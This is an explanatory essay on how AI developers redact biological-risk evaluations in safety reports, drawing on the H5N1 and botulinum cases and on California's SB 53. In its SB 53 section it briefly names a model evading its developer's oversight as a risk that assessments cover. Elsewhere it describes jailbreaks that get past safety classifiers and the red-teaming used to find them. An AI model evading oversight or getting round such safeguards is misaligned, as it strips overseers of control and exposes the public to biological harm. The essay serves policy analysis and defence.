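# Redacted public safety reports and confidential government annexes on AI biological risk

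## What a redacted safety report is and what biological tests it describes

A redacted safety report is an AI developer's account of the dangers of its models and its precautions against them, with some passages openly removed. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, among others, publish such reports on their frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose systems. Developers test for biological danger before releasing a model because one that can explain laboratory work to a student can in principle explain it to someone who wants to grow and release a pathogen. A full account of the tests, including the questions, the answers and the weak points of the safeguards, might help that same person, so developers publish only part of it. A government body or an outside reviewer sometimes sees more, but in other cases nobody outside the company does.

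### The documents

Developers first published safety reports voluntarily. California's SB 53, a September 2025 law, made publication compulsory for the largest developers (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

A *frontier AI framework* is a developer's set of standing rules, defined in SB 53 as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". Under the law, a catastrophic risk is one that could contribute, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to over a billion dollars of damage. The law lists expert-level help with a biological weapon as one way this could happen. One example of a framework is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026. In that policy, Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for more serious dangers, such as threats to human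 existence, and it addresses the statutory definition in separate compliance documents.

A *system card* (or model card) describes a model's tests and safeguards and is published with the model. SB 53 requires developers to publish a *transparency report* at the same time, with basic facts such as the model's release date and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and state how much outside evaluators were involved. A developer may include all this in its system card instead of publishing a separate report.

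Anthropic invented the *Risk Report*. It published the first under its current policy, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), in February 2026 and plans a new one every three to six months. Each report covers the company's models together, including some that only its staff use, and uses test results and safeguards to assess the overall level of risk. The August 2026 edition ran to 186 pages, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The February report relies heavily on the system cards for capability results, so readers need both to follow the biological argument from test score to risk level.

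### The biological tests

A biological evaluation measures how much a model could help someone make or use a biological weapon. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, classified the evaluation methods in a December 2024 taxonomy.

The cheapest method is the benchmark, a fixed list of questions or tasks that a developer can run on one model after another. Benchmarks may include multiple-choice questions, open-ended questions, or tasks that the model carries out with software tools. *RSP Evaluations*, a set of notes on the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model scored 0.574 on a set of virology questions. The lowest score among the models compared was 0.40. Such scores are easy to compare, but they measure knowledge and reasoning on paper, and a person who has the right answer may still fail in the lab.

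In expert red-teaming, specialists act as attackers. They talk with the model, follow up on its answers and look for dangerous help not covered by any fixed list of questions. The result is largely their judgement, supported by transcripts.

Uplift trials compare people who attempt a task with the model to people who attempt it without, and the difference in their performance is the uplift. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines harmful uplift as the marginal increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow. The result depends heavily on what the model is compared with. In the virology trial for Mythos Preview, participants with that model made an average of 4.3 critical failures, against 6.6 for those with the older Claude Opus 4.6. This measures the gain over a previous model rather than over the internet. On another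 measure in the same trial, mean scores ranged from 0.27 in the control condition to 0.68 for an agentic version of Mythos Preview. Most uplift trials test only written plans, but a few include laboratory work. Frontier Model Forum's *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges* describes a large laboratory study of whether AI helps non-experts carry out expert-level biological tasks. The Forum, an industry body, funded the study jointly with the non-profit Sentinel Bio.

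Safeguard tests check whether the protections around a model work. Developers usually measure a model's capability before adding these protections, then test the protections separately. Anthropic's protections include classifiers, programs that screen conversations and block dangerous ones. The company tests them through red-teaming and by paying bounties to outsiders who find a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past the block.

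The developer uses all of this to judge whether a model has reached a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. Anthropic has two such thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make and deploy a known type of weapon with catastrophic potential. It crosses the higher one, CB-2, if it can replace the rare specialists, perhaps a few hundred worldwide, whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new type of weapon with that potential. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that the model had CB-1 capabilities but fell short of CB-2.

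Judgements about the higher threshold now depend less on test scores than they once did. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* that models keep reaching the top of the formal tests, so Anthropic has come to rely on red-teaming, uplift trials and tabletop exercises. Outside researchers reached much the same view in MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, finding that most of the case rests on the model's failure to show expert-level ideas and strategic judgement in red-teaming. This makes redaction harder, because a benchmark score can be published without its questions, but an expert's reasons for finding a model's weapon design unconvincing are much harder to separate from the design.

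### What each part of a result could give away

A reader needs most parts of a test result to make sense of any one of them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed reporting standard, illustrates this with example passages. In one, the test has 48 multi-part questions on laboratory procedure. In another, a score below 60 percent counts as strong evidence that a model lacks expert-level troubleshooting skill, because 60 percent is the human baseline, the score that science undergraduates achieve.

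Suppose that a single test had both features and that a model scored 55 percent, below the threshold. If each of the 48 questions counted as right or wrong, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 41 to 69 percent, which includes the threshold and scores well above it. The score would also depend on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and number of attempts that the testers allowed. A model with one attempt and no tools may miss a threshold that it would reach with ten attempts and a search engine. A report that gave only "55 percent, below threshold" would therefore be of little use, even though it was accurate.

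None of the numbers in that example would help anyone build a weapon. The case for keeping other parts of the result secret rests on the idea of an information hazard, a risk that arises when true information becomes known to someone who could misuse it. The argument is that a good biological test covers the steps that hold attackers back, so its questions identify those steps and high-scoring answers show how to get past them. Publication makes both available to every reader, and the developer cannot undo it. Most readers would use the material to check the test, but a single reader who used it for an attack could do disproportionate harm. McCaslin and colleagues give as examples detailed information on acquiring weapons, on critical parts of the chain of attack, and on particular pathogens where the facts are not widely known.

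In Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, a brief of March 2025, the industry body adds the attention hazard: a report may alert people to a form of misuse they had not considered, even if it contains no instructions. The brief sorts information into what developers can publish, what they should share only in trusted networks (government agencies, known researchers, other developers) and what they should keep private. The parts of a result fall out roughly like this:

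| Part of a result | What publication could reveal | Treatment proposed by Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Test items and model answers | Steps or fixes that an attacker lacks | Publish harmless or partly blacked-out examples; restrict the rest |
| Sample size and participants' expertise | Almost nothing | Publish, with the study's limitations |
| Total score and human baseline | At most, which model is worth trying | Publish |
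| Elicitation | How to get more out of the model | Trusted networks, with experts divided |
| Overall conclusion | Little beyond the level of danger | Publish the general risk level |
| A safeguard's weak point | A way past the protection while it stays open | Keep private until fixed, or for a set time |

Test questions are the clearest case for withholding, but developers can still publish parts of them. In a sample question by McCaslin and colleagues, the pathogen, the characteristic and the steps of the answer are redacted, while the text left visible shows that the task calls for a detailed protocol to alter a pathogen. An accompanying note gives the question's difficulty as medium for the test. Outsiders can judge from this what kind of skill the test requires, but they cannot check whether the answer key is correct.

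The two interests conflict most directly over elicitation. Details that help a researcher judge whether the testers tried hard enough could also show a malicious user how to get more out of the model. Many of the experts whom Frontier Model Forum consulted wanted these details public, but they didn't agree enough for the details to go in the open tier. As a compromise, the brief suggests that a developer state the hours spent or the general kind of tool used.

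Disclosing a safeguard's weak point is less hazardous once the gap has been closed. The brief therefore allows wider sharing after a repair or after a fixed period such as twelve months. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report disclosed a gap that had already closed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* recounts the company's disclosure that its biological classifiers had not run on contractors' conversations between May 2025 and April 2026. The news was embarrassing, but by August it was of little use to an attacker.

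The brief also lets the level of disclosure depend on the test results. Some experts want more openness when a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because outsiders need to check the claim and the tests have produced less harmful detail to withhold. If a model crosses a threshold, the developer may keep most of the harmful detail private and publish little more than the risk level. This makes sense, but it means the public gets less evidence about more dangerous models. The brief draws on developers' own thinking, and for some items, such as training data and custom-built benchmarks, it cites proprietary concerns as well as the risk of misuse.

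### Marked gaps, silent gaps and summaries

Developers can leave a detail out in three ways, and the reader's position differs in each.

A *marked redaction* is a removal that the reader can see. For example, the contents list of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report has an entry listed only as "[Appendix redacted]", between the appendices on protection levels and the security of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). In its policy, Anthropic says it will disclose every redaction in the public version and try to give a brief justification, which it warns will often be "very high-level".

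A *silent omission* leaves no sign in the text that anything is missing. Mowshowitz praised the August Risk Report for its candour, but wrote in Don't Worry About the Vase's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that his favourable view holds "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". An omission may have an innocent cause. McCaslin and colleagues found that model reports often omit basic details of method, and they point out that developers write them on aggressive commercial schedules. A missing sample size probably has more to do with haste than with biosecurity, but readers cannot tell from the report alone.

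A *summary* lies between the two. The reader knows that the text is condensed but cannot tell which details were left out. SB 53 requires large developers to summarize their assessments, and to explain redactions when they remove information from a published document. Under that wording, a detail that was never in the summary seems to need no explanation.

In its June 2026 policy proposals, Anthropic (2026) suggests a test for how much any of these methods may remove. It argues that readers of a public risk report should be able to reach a similar conclusion about the level of risk as someone with all of the developer's information. This standard is demanding, and only someone who has read both the public and unredacted versions can tell whether a report meets it.

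### Who has the full text

That person may not exist outside the company. There are four possible holders of the full text:

- **The developer alone.** SB 53 requires no more than this. At Anthropic it still means a fair number of people, since the policy promises the final unredacted Risk Report to at least 200 employees.
- **A government body.** Material that completes a published report and goes to a government but not to the public is a confidential annex. A redaction is no evidence that one exists.
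- **An auditor**, who checks whether the developer followed its own procedures. Anthropic plans a review of this kind about once a year and limits it to procedure, so it would not settle whether a biological conclusion is right.
- **A reviewer whom the developer chooses**, who judges the argument itself. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, read five passages that the public cannot see, as it explains in METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Those passages concerned the automation of research, and the review is no check on the biological chapters.

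McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers share details too sensitive to publish with an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and include that party's statement in the report. The statement tells readers that someone without a stake in the product has seen the details withheld from them.

Four questions therefore apply to any of these documents:

1. What has the developer withheld?
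2. Has it marked the gap?
3. What reason does it give?
4. Who has the full text?

The third question applies even to redactions in a chapter on biology, because they may not have been made for public safety. Anthropic's policy also allows redaction for legal duties, intellectual property and personal privacy, and a black bar looks the same whatever the reason. Readers can answer only the second question from the contents entry for the missing appendix of February 2026.

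## Earlier biology papers with details withheld: bird flu and botulinum toxin

Biologists argued over redacted publication years before AI developers began doing it, and two of their disputes are well documented. In December 2011 the US government asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave experimental details out of two papers on bird flu, and promised to share those details with scientists who needed them. The plan for sharing them failed, and both papers appeared in full. In October 2013 the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* published two papers on a botulinum toxin without the toxin's genetic sequence. The papers' most alarming claim, that no existing antitoxin worked against the toxin, later proved wrong.

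### The request to redact the bird flu papers

The H5N1 strain of bird flu rarely infected people and did not spread easily between them, but it had killed about 60 percent of those known to have caught it. Two teams with funding from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) made versions that spread through the air between ferrets, a common stand-in for humans in flu research. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam sent his team's paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison sent his to *Nature*. Nobody had known whether H5N1 could adapt to spread among mammals, so the finding was a warning to health officials. The experimental details might also have helped someone make such a virus.

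Officials submitted both manuscripts to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of 23 non-governmental experts, according to AFP (2011). The board could only advise and had no legal authority over the articles, as *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* notes. Its members agreed unanimously that the journals should publish the general conclusions but not the methods and other details that would let a reader repeat the experiments. In a January 2012 article, reprinted in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), they called this recommendation unprecedented in the life sciences and said that the harm of full publication exceeded its benefits.

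Laboratories that monitor flu in birds and people could also use the details to look for the mutations, so NIH announced that the government was working on secure access for people "with a legitimate need". Anthony Fauci, who directed NIH's infectious disease institute, told AFP that any researcher with appropriate credentials would get the information, and that it was "not like classified information".

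### Why the need-to-know channel never opened

The government had no such system when it promised one. The policy scholar John Steinbruner had studied a similar scenario about five years earlier and concluded that the government would need a way to give such findings to a limited, vetted group. He said in Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire* that his team had notified the board, to no effect. Paul Keim, a geneticist on the board and at one time its chair, said that working out how to distribute the findings was "not our job".

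The World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 participants together in Geneva on 16 and 17 February 2012 to consider the question. Unlike most readers of a redacted document, they read both the full and the redacted versions, under tight security. They agreed that redaction was "not viable" for these two papers, because the public health need was urgent and nobody could quickly set up a lawful channel for sharing the details. Someone would have had to decide who qualified to receive them, run the system and keep the details confidential after they had reached laboratories in many countries. Some participants also doubted that redaction would work at all, because the methods were familiar enough for a knowledgeable scientist to work out what was missing.

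Restricting the results might also have led some countries to stop sending flu samples because they saw it as a breach of a 2011 WHO agreement, according to the Congressional Research Service's March 2013 report *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*. The agreement entitles countries that supply flu viruses to share in the benefits of research on them.

Export law made selective sharing harder than either full publication or complete secrecy. US export rules cover technical information about listed pathogens, but they exempt "fundamental research", meaning results that scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. Research loses the exemption if the government requires a security review before publication. Sending the results to a foreign colleague, or showing them to a foreign national inside the United States, may then require a licence. In *Redaction of Sensitive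 Data in the Publication of Dual Use Research*, Casadevall, Enquist and colleagues (2013) recall the board learning that, because of export rules and other factors, the flu papers' methods and results had to be published in full or not at all. Several of these writers had sat on the board, including the microbiologist Michael Imperiale, who said in a report carried by WRVO (2012) that officials had first led members to expect a sharing system and later told them it was impossible.

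Ken Berns, another member, was blunter in *One Study, Two Paths*, saying that there was no good international mechanism and that "no agency was willing to take it on". The Congressional Research Service thought enough federal money might overcome these problems, since the government already vets researchers who handle dangerous pathogens. But the Department of Health and Human Services judged the idea infeasible for the two flu papers.

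### The board's reversal in March 2012

The board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised manuscripts. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications. In NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority wrote that the revised papers did not appear to enable misuse in the near term, because the mutations did not seem to produce a virus both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. The majority also cited new evidence that the data could help flu surveillance, and was concerned that redaction would damage international cooperation. The minority thought that Fouchier's paper was "immediately and directly enabling" and that surveillance systems were too weak to make much use of the data soon.

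It is hard to say how far the reversal reflected a lower estimate of the danger. The members had seen new material, including unpublished field data and a classified briefing. But redaction, which they had preferred in 2011, was no longer available, so they had to choose between full publication and none. Some of the 12 votes for full publication may therefore have come from members who still preferred redaction. One dissenter, Michael Osterholm, called the security briefing incomplete and useless, as Scientific American reported in *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications*. NIH rejected the wider charge that it had slanted the meeting, and told him that work on a secure mechanism was continuing, according to CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB*.

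*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. No redacted version ever appeared, so the case offers little evidence of how well readers could have judged one. It does show that redacting a paper requires a working channel for sharing the withheld details, set up in advance. Because no such channel existed, the government's request for partial secrecy left a choice between publishing everything and publishing nothing. The board urged the government to build a channel for future cases, but *Nature*'s editors said they would not consider redacting key details or limiting access again.

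A channel for sharing the confidential parts of AI safety reports may be easier to build, because a handful of people can check a safety argument, while the flu data had to reach surveillance laboratories around the world to be useful. Some outside reviewers have already read passages that developers withheld from the public.

### The botulinum toxin called "type H"

Botulinum toxin is the most poisonous substance known, and the US government stockpiles antitoxin in case of an attack. Scientists had known of seven types, the last discovered in 1970. Then a team led by Stephen Arnon at the California Department of Public Health found what looked like an eighth in a sample from a sick baby. The team named it type H and reported that none of the available antitoxins neutralized it.

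Arnon's team proposed omitting the sequence so that nobody could use it to make the toxin before an antitoxin was ready. The journal waived its rule that authors deposit such data in a public database, and planned to release the sequence once an antitoxin existed, according to CIDRAP News' *Scientists find new botulinum toxin, withhold genetic details*. The paper openly marked the redaction and gave the reason for it. Casadevall and colleagues knew of no earlier example of this in the life sciences and praised it as responsible publishing. They also asked how other scientists would get the data to confirm the work, who would count as a responsible scientist, and whether the secrecy would expire.

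Part of the public explanation for withholding the sequence was wrong. The journal's editors had written that the authors consulted several federal agencies and "received approval" to publish without it. Korch (2014), in *Clarification Regarding Novel Clostridium botulinum Toxin*, replied for the Department of Health and Human Services that the government had not seen the manuscripts, had no authority to approve them and had not recommended withholding anything. California's health department also withdrew its statement to the media that federal agencies had asked for the omission. For about seven months, readers had reason to think that the government had approved a decision that the authors and the journal had made themselves.

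The more serious problem was access to the bacterial strain that made the toxin. Most of what is known about this comes from NPR's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin* (2014), which drew on internal emails.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2011 | The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) first asks California for the strain |
| May 2012 | Federal officials ask Arnon for it again at a meeting |
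| October 2013 | The journal publishes both papers without the sequence |
| January 2014 | CDC receives the strain |
| December 2014 | Scientists at the Food and Drug Administration publish the sequence; CDC's finding that the stockpiled antitoxin works becomes public |
| June 2015 | CDC and the University of Wisconsin publish their full tests |

Federal officials wanted the strain so they could test the stockpiled antitoxin against it. In September 2012 an NIH biodefence official, Michael Kurilla, wrote to Arnon that without a live strain he would "simply declare defeat" on a potentially serious vulnerability. Outside laboratories could not get access either. Andreas Rummel of Hannover Medical School asked repeatedly for the sequence, and says Arnon told him to search the web for Iran and botulinum toxin. The journal's editors later said they had expected the authors to share strains and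 data with reputable scientists, but their decision to publish had not ensured this.

Arnon also warned the editors that anyone could request the sequence under California's Public Records Act, and his team kept it off computer hard drives. His concern was reasonable, and it applies whenever a public body holds sensitive material. But NPR used the same law to obtain the emails that revealed how long federal scientists had been waiting.

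### How long the error lasted

Once CDC had the strain, its scientists found that the stockpiled antitoxin protected mice. The toxin was a hybrid of two known types. CDC's Robert Tauxe explained in NPR's *Worries About Unusual Botulinum Toxin Prove Unfounded* (2014) that the part the immune system recognizes closely resembles type A, so antibodies against type A work on it.

Susan Maslanka, who led the CDC study, told CIDRAP News that the California team had used an older military antitoxin. She guessed that it may have been less potent, so the original result was not necessarily careless. The new toxin was also harder to neutralize than the known ones. *Novel Botulinum Neurotoxins*, a later review, reports that it was neutralized between 20 and more than 500 times less efficiently than the standard toxins, depending on the antitoxin. The correction removed the claim that the country had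 no defence, but some of the concern behind that claim was sound.

Withholding the strain and the sequence very probably delayed this correction, and withholding the strain mattered more. CDC gave a public answer about eleven months after receiving the strain. At that pace, if CDC had been sent the strain in 2011, it would have had an answer by the end of 2012, before the journal published anything. The missing sequence cannot explain the delay before October 2013, but it did hinder checking after that. Eric Johnson of the University of Wisconsin told NPR that with the gene, his laboratory could have made the toxin and studied it definitively. Rummel said that even part of the sequence would have improved diagnosis, because existing tests could not identify patients with the new toxin.

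An expert could still suspect the mistake from the published text. In *Validity of Botulinum Neurotoxin Serotype H*, Johnson (2014) used the authors' own results to argue that the toxin was mainly a hybrid of types A and F, and questioned whether they had validated their antitoxins. He could not settle the matter without the material. Withholding data can hide an error like this even when the redaction is marked and the authors act in good faith. The condition for releasing the sequence made things worse, because the journal was waiting for an antitoxin that was already in the national stockpile. Although the California error overstated a danger, secrecy would also hide an error in a safety report that understated one.

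### Whether the delay bought time for defence

Defenders of the redaction reply that it served its purpose. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist and member of the biosecurity board, argued in 2013 that limited communication could "buy time" to develop countermeasures. He thought the choice between open publication and formal classification was too narrow, since classification could hinder the research needed for a defence. The authors' evidence at the time indicated that the toxin was lethal and untreatable, and a sequence cannot be taken back once it is public. If they had been right, the fourteen months before the sequence was released would have been valuable. California's health department defended its caution on similar grounds, saying that it could proceed slowly because there was no immediate threat.

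This is a good argument for keeping the sequence from the general public, but it does not justify keeping the strain from CDC, because time helps a defence only if the people building it have something to work on. One of the journal's reviewers accepted that immediate release was too risky but advised the authors to wait a year or two and then publish everything, since the paper had little value for biodefence without the sequence. Relman himself warned that secrecy could offer only temporary benefits and would endanger research if scientists used it casually or often.

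Keim, who had said in 2011 that distribution was not the board's job, took a middle position in a 2015 commentary that CIDRAP News summarized. He praised the authors for recognizing the risk and the journal for publishing the warning without the dangerous details. He also approved of how other laboratories eventually got the strain, under the federal rules for vetted researchers who handle dangerous pathogens. But he thought they should have received it sooner, perhaps before publication, and that the authors could have shared the sequence confidentially under a legal agreement. Instead, scientists had to determine the sequence again. To stop researchers from using security as a pretext for shutting out competitors, he suggested leaving such data with a third party that has no stake in the work, or setting a date for its release.

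## What California's SB 53 lets developers redact, and who keeps the full text

Since California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, AI developers may redact the safety documents they have to publish, as long as they explain the redactions and keep the removed text themselves for five years. The law doesn't require them to send that text to the state, and it requires neither of the precautions that Keim suggested for withheld data. Developers can often avoid redaction by keeping their account of biological test results short, because the law requires only a summary.

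### Who and what the law covers

A developer's duties depend on how much computing power it uses and on its revenue. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A company that has trained such a model, or begun to, is a frontier developer. It is a *large* frontier developer if it and its affiliates had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. An earlier version of the bill set the threshold at $100 million, and legislators raised it in response to opponents, according to a September 2025 analysis by the California Assembly.

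Only large developers must publish a framework and report on their catastrophic-risk tests. The ban on misleading the public about catastrophic risk also covers smaller frontier developers, but the penalty clause applies only to large ones, so the ban has little force against smaller ones.

Under SB 53, expert-level help with making or releasing a biological weapon counts as a catastrophic risk only if the danger is foreseeable and material and the possible harm meets the law's threshold.

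SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from information that anyone can find in a similar form outside an AI model. This exception matters a good deal for biology because many laboratory methods are in textbooks and journals, and a developer could argue that a model that repeats them poses no catastrophic risk under the law. The argument is weaker when the model works out why a particular experiment failed, since no textbook contains that advice in a similar form. But the developer is the first to judge whether the exception applies, and readers may never learn that the developer relied on it.

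### What a large developer must publish

A large developer's framework must describe its approach to ten subjects, including the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, the safeguards it applies when a model reaches them, and its use of outside assessors. The developer chooses the thresholds itself. After publishing the framework, the developer must comply with it, review it at least once a year, and publish any material change with a justification within 30 days.

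Developers must publish the transparency report, which may be part of a system card, with each new or substantially modified model. In it, a large developer must summarize its risk assessments, their results and the other steps it took under its framework. The law does not specify how long or detailed these summaries must be, and it does not require them to include the sample size, the human baseline or the elicitation methods. It encourages but does not require developers to match or exceed the industry's best practice in these disclosures.

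According to another California Assembly analysis, committee amendments to an earlier version of the bill would have required developers to include capability thresholds in their transparency reports and disclose when a model exceeded one. The final law lists thresholds only among the subjects of the framework. It does not explicitly require developers to disclose that a model has crossed a threshold, though an honest summary of results would be hard to write without mentioning it.

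A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a model, which means making the model available to a third party for use. Giving a model to outsiders mainly so that they can evaluate it does not count as deployment. A company that tests a model for biological risk and then uses it only internally does not have to publish a report on it.

### The redaction clause

Section 22757.12(f) lets a developer make redactions that are "necessary" to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety, or the national security of the United States. The developer may also redact to comply with federal or state law.

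Public safety is the obvious ground for withholding a step in a virology protocol. The trade-secret ground could cover a benchmark the company paid specialists to write, even if the questions would be useless to an attacker. Both grounds may apply to the same passage, and a developer that wants to keep its tests from competitors has a strong incentive to cite safety first.

"Necessary" is stricter than "useful" or "appropriate". If a developer could protect the public by removing the name of one reagent, removing the whole page seems unnecessary. But the law has no procedure for checking whether a redaction is necessary before publication. The developer decides, and the Attorney General can challenge that decision in court afterwards.

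The developer must also "describe the character and justification of the redaction" in the published version. A note such as "we removed two laboratory steps because they would help someone grow the pathogen" does both. "Removed for safety" gives a justification but does not describe the kind of material removed. The shorter note might still comply, because the developer has to explain only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". That limit is sensible because a very precise description could reveal what was removed, but it also means the most sensitive redactions may have the vaguest explanations.

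Finally, the developer must keep the unredacted information for five years. The clause does not state when the five years begin, and it does not require the developer to release the information when they end. The law sets penalties for failing to publish or transmit a compliant document, making misleading statements, failing to report incidents and breaking one's own framework. It does not specifically penalize discarding the retained information early, although a court might find some other way to punish it.

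These duties apply to documents that a developer publishes to comply with this section of the law, but companies also publish safety documents that no law requires. Since Anthropic keeps its compliance documents separate, the marked gap in its February 2026 Risk Report may be due more to company policy than to SB 53. A system card can run to hundreds of pages when the law requires only a few summaries, and the statute is unclear on whether a developer must explain a redaction in the voluntary pages.

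### What the state receives

Under SB 53, developers send two kinds of report to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), and neither is the text redacted from a published document. The office's web page on the law, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, links to a portal where developers can submit both confidentially.

One is a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the developer's internal use of its models. Large developers send it to OES every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set. The drafters were evidently thinking of dangers such as a model evading its developer's oversight, which is listed in the framework clause. The assessment could also cover biological risk if, for example, staff had access to a model without its biological safeguards. Even then, OES would get only a summary, and the law gives it no power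 to ask for the full assessment.

The other is a report of a critical safety incident, which a developer must normally file within 15 days of discovering it. For biology, the relevant kind of incident is harm that results when a catastrophic risk materializes. A worrying test result therefore does not qualify, and a failed attack probably doesn't either, which leaves a gap in reporting. Governor Gavin Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, September 2026) refers to several apparent attempts by individuals to make bioweapons with AI products. If nobody was harmed, the developers probably had no duty under SB 53 to report those attempts to OES.

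| Document | Who receives it | Can the public read it? |
|---|---|---|
| Framework and transparency report | Everyone | Yes, with any redactions |
| Text redacted from either | Nobody outside the company, unless it chooses to share | No |
| Summary of risk from internal use | OES | No |
| Critical safety incident report | OES, which may pass it to other state bodies or the federal government | No, only anonymized totals from 2027 |
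| Protected report by an employee | The Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people in the company | No, only anonymized totals from 2027 |

The last three kinds of report are exempt from the California Public Records Act. This exemption addresses Arnon's worry about public records requests, at least for the reports the state was expected to hold. CalMatters (2025) listed the confidentiality of incident reports as one of the ways the law stops short of full public visibility.

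The public records exemption does not mention unredacted transparency reports, presumably because no clause requires developers to send them to the state. A developer that volunteered its full biological results to OES would have to rely on some other exemption, and its lawyers might well advise against it. California has shown it can write a rule to keep such material confidential, so fear of public records requests is a poor reason to leave the full text with the company.

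### One biological finding under the law

An invented example shows how much the wording matters. A large developer runs an uplift trial before releasing a model. Sixty people with basic training in biology write plans for recovering a dangerous virus, half using the model and half using only the internet. The internet group averages 30 out of 100 and the model group averages 55. Experts who read the transcripts find that most of the gain comes from one step, where the model identifies a mistake that usually ruins the culture. The developer's framework sets the threshold at 60, so the company concludes that the model is below it.

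The trial is an assessment under the framework, so the transparency report must summarize both the trial and its result. The developer could write this up in at least three ways:

- **A full account with one black bar.** The developer publishes the design, the scores and the experts' explanation, and removes only the name of the step. It has to explain the redaction and keep the missing words for five years.
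- **Two accurate sentences.** The developer writes that participants with the model produced better plans than those without it, and that the model remained below the threshold. Nobody outside learns about the step, the scores or the number of participants. On a plain reading the developer has redacted nothing, so it has no gap to explain and no duty under this clause to keep the details.
- **A false reassurance.** The developer writes that the trial found no meaningful uplift. This is untrue, and it exposes the company to a penalty.

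The two-sentence version leaves out what a reader needs to judge the conclusion. With only 30 people in the model group, the margin of error could easily extend past the threshold, so "below the threshold" would describe the average accurately but would be weak evidence that the model is safe.

OES would receive none of the three versions. The finding concerns a model being prepared for public release and nobody has been hurt, so it belongs in neither of the reports that developers send the office, unless the developer also uses it to assess the risk from internal use.

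### Whether a thin summary counts as a redaction

A developer that preferred the two-sentence version would have a good legal argument that leaving a detail out of a summary is not redacting it. The law requires "summaries" of assessments and results, but allows "redactions" to the documents that a developer publishes. A redaction removes something from a document, and a detail that was never in the summary has not been removed from it. Every summary leaves things out, so if each omission were a redaction, a developer would have to list and justify almost everything it did not include. Legislators are unlikely to have wanted that. The subsection that encourages fuller disclosure without requiring it also suggests that they knew some summaries would be thin.

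SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from their models or about how they manage that risk. An accurate statement can still mislead because of what it omits. If a developer knew that its own statisticians doubted a result, reporting it as "below the threshold" without qualification might well be misleading. The same goes for a report that described four reassuring tests and left out a fifth that went badly.

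The Attorney General could also argue that a summary that omits the main finding is not a summary, so the developer has failed to publish a compliant document. Courts must interpret the act liberally to serve its purposes, and the legislature's findings treat transparency as among the most important. If a developer's framework also commits it to marking every omission from a biological chapter, an unmarked omission breaches the framework, which is itself a violation.

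These replies would catch a summary that misleads readers about the danger, but they do much less about an accurate summary that gives too little evidence. A developer that leaves out the sample size, the elicitation and the experts' reasons has probably broken no rule if its conclusion is sound. The law also protects statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, which would cover many errors of judgement about an ambiguous trial.

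This gives developers an incentive to publish less. A company that publishes a long account with redactions has to explain them, defend them as necessary and keep the full text, while a company that publishes a single paragraph with nothing redacted has none of these duties. The reasons to publish a detailed system card therefore have to come from outside the law, such as the company's own policy, pressure from researchers or a wish to look responsible.

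The penalty is also modest. Each violation carries a fine of up to $1 million, depending on its severity, and only the Attorney General can sue. That maximum is no more than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for even the smallest company that counts as a large developer. Fines for several violations could add up, and the embarrassment of losing such a case might matter more than the fine.

### What the Attorney General can demand

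SB 53 does not give the Attorney General power to demand the unredacted text, but it leaves powers under other laws intact. One of these, in California's Government Code from section 11180 onward, allows the heads of state departments, including the Attorney General, to subpoena records when investigating possible violations of the law. If the Attorney General sued a developer, the state could also obtain the withheld passages through pretrial discovery.

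The Attorney General can therefore probably get the full text of a particular report, but only by opening an investigation into the company that wrote it. Before that can happen, someone has to suspect a problem in a passage that nobody outside the company has read.

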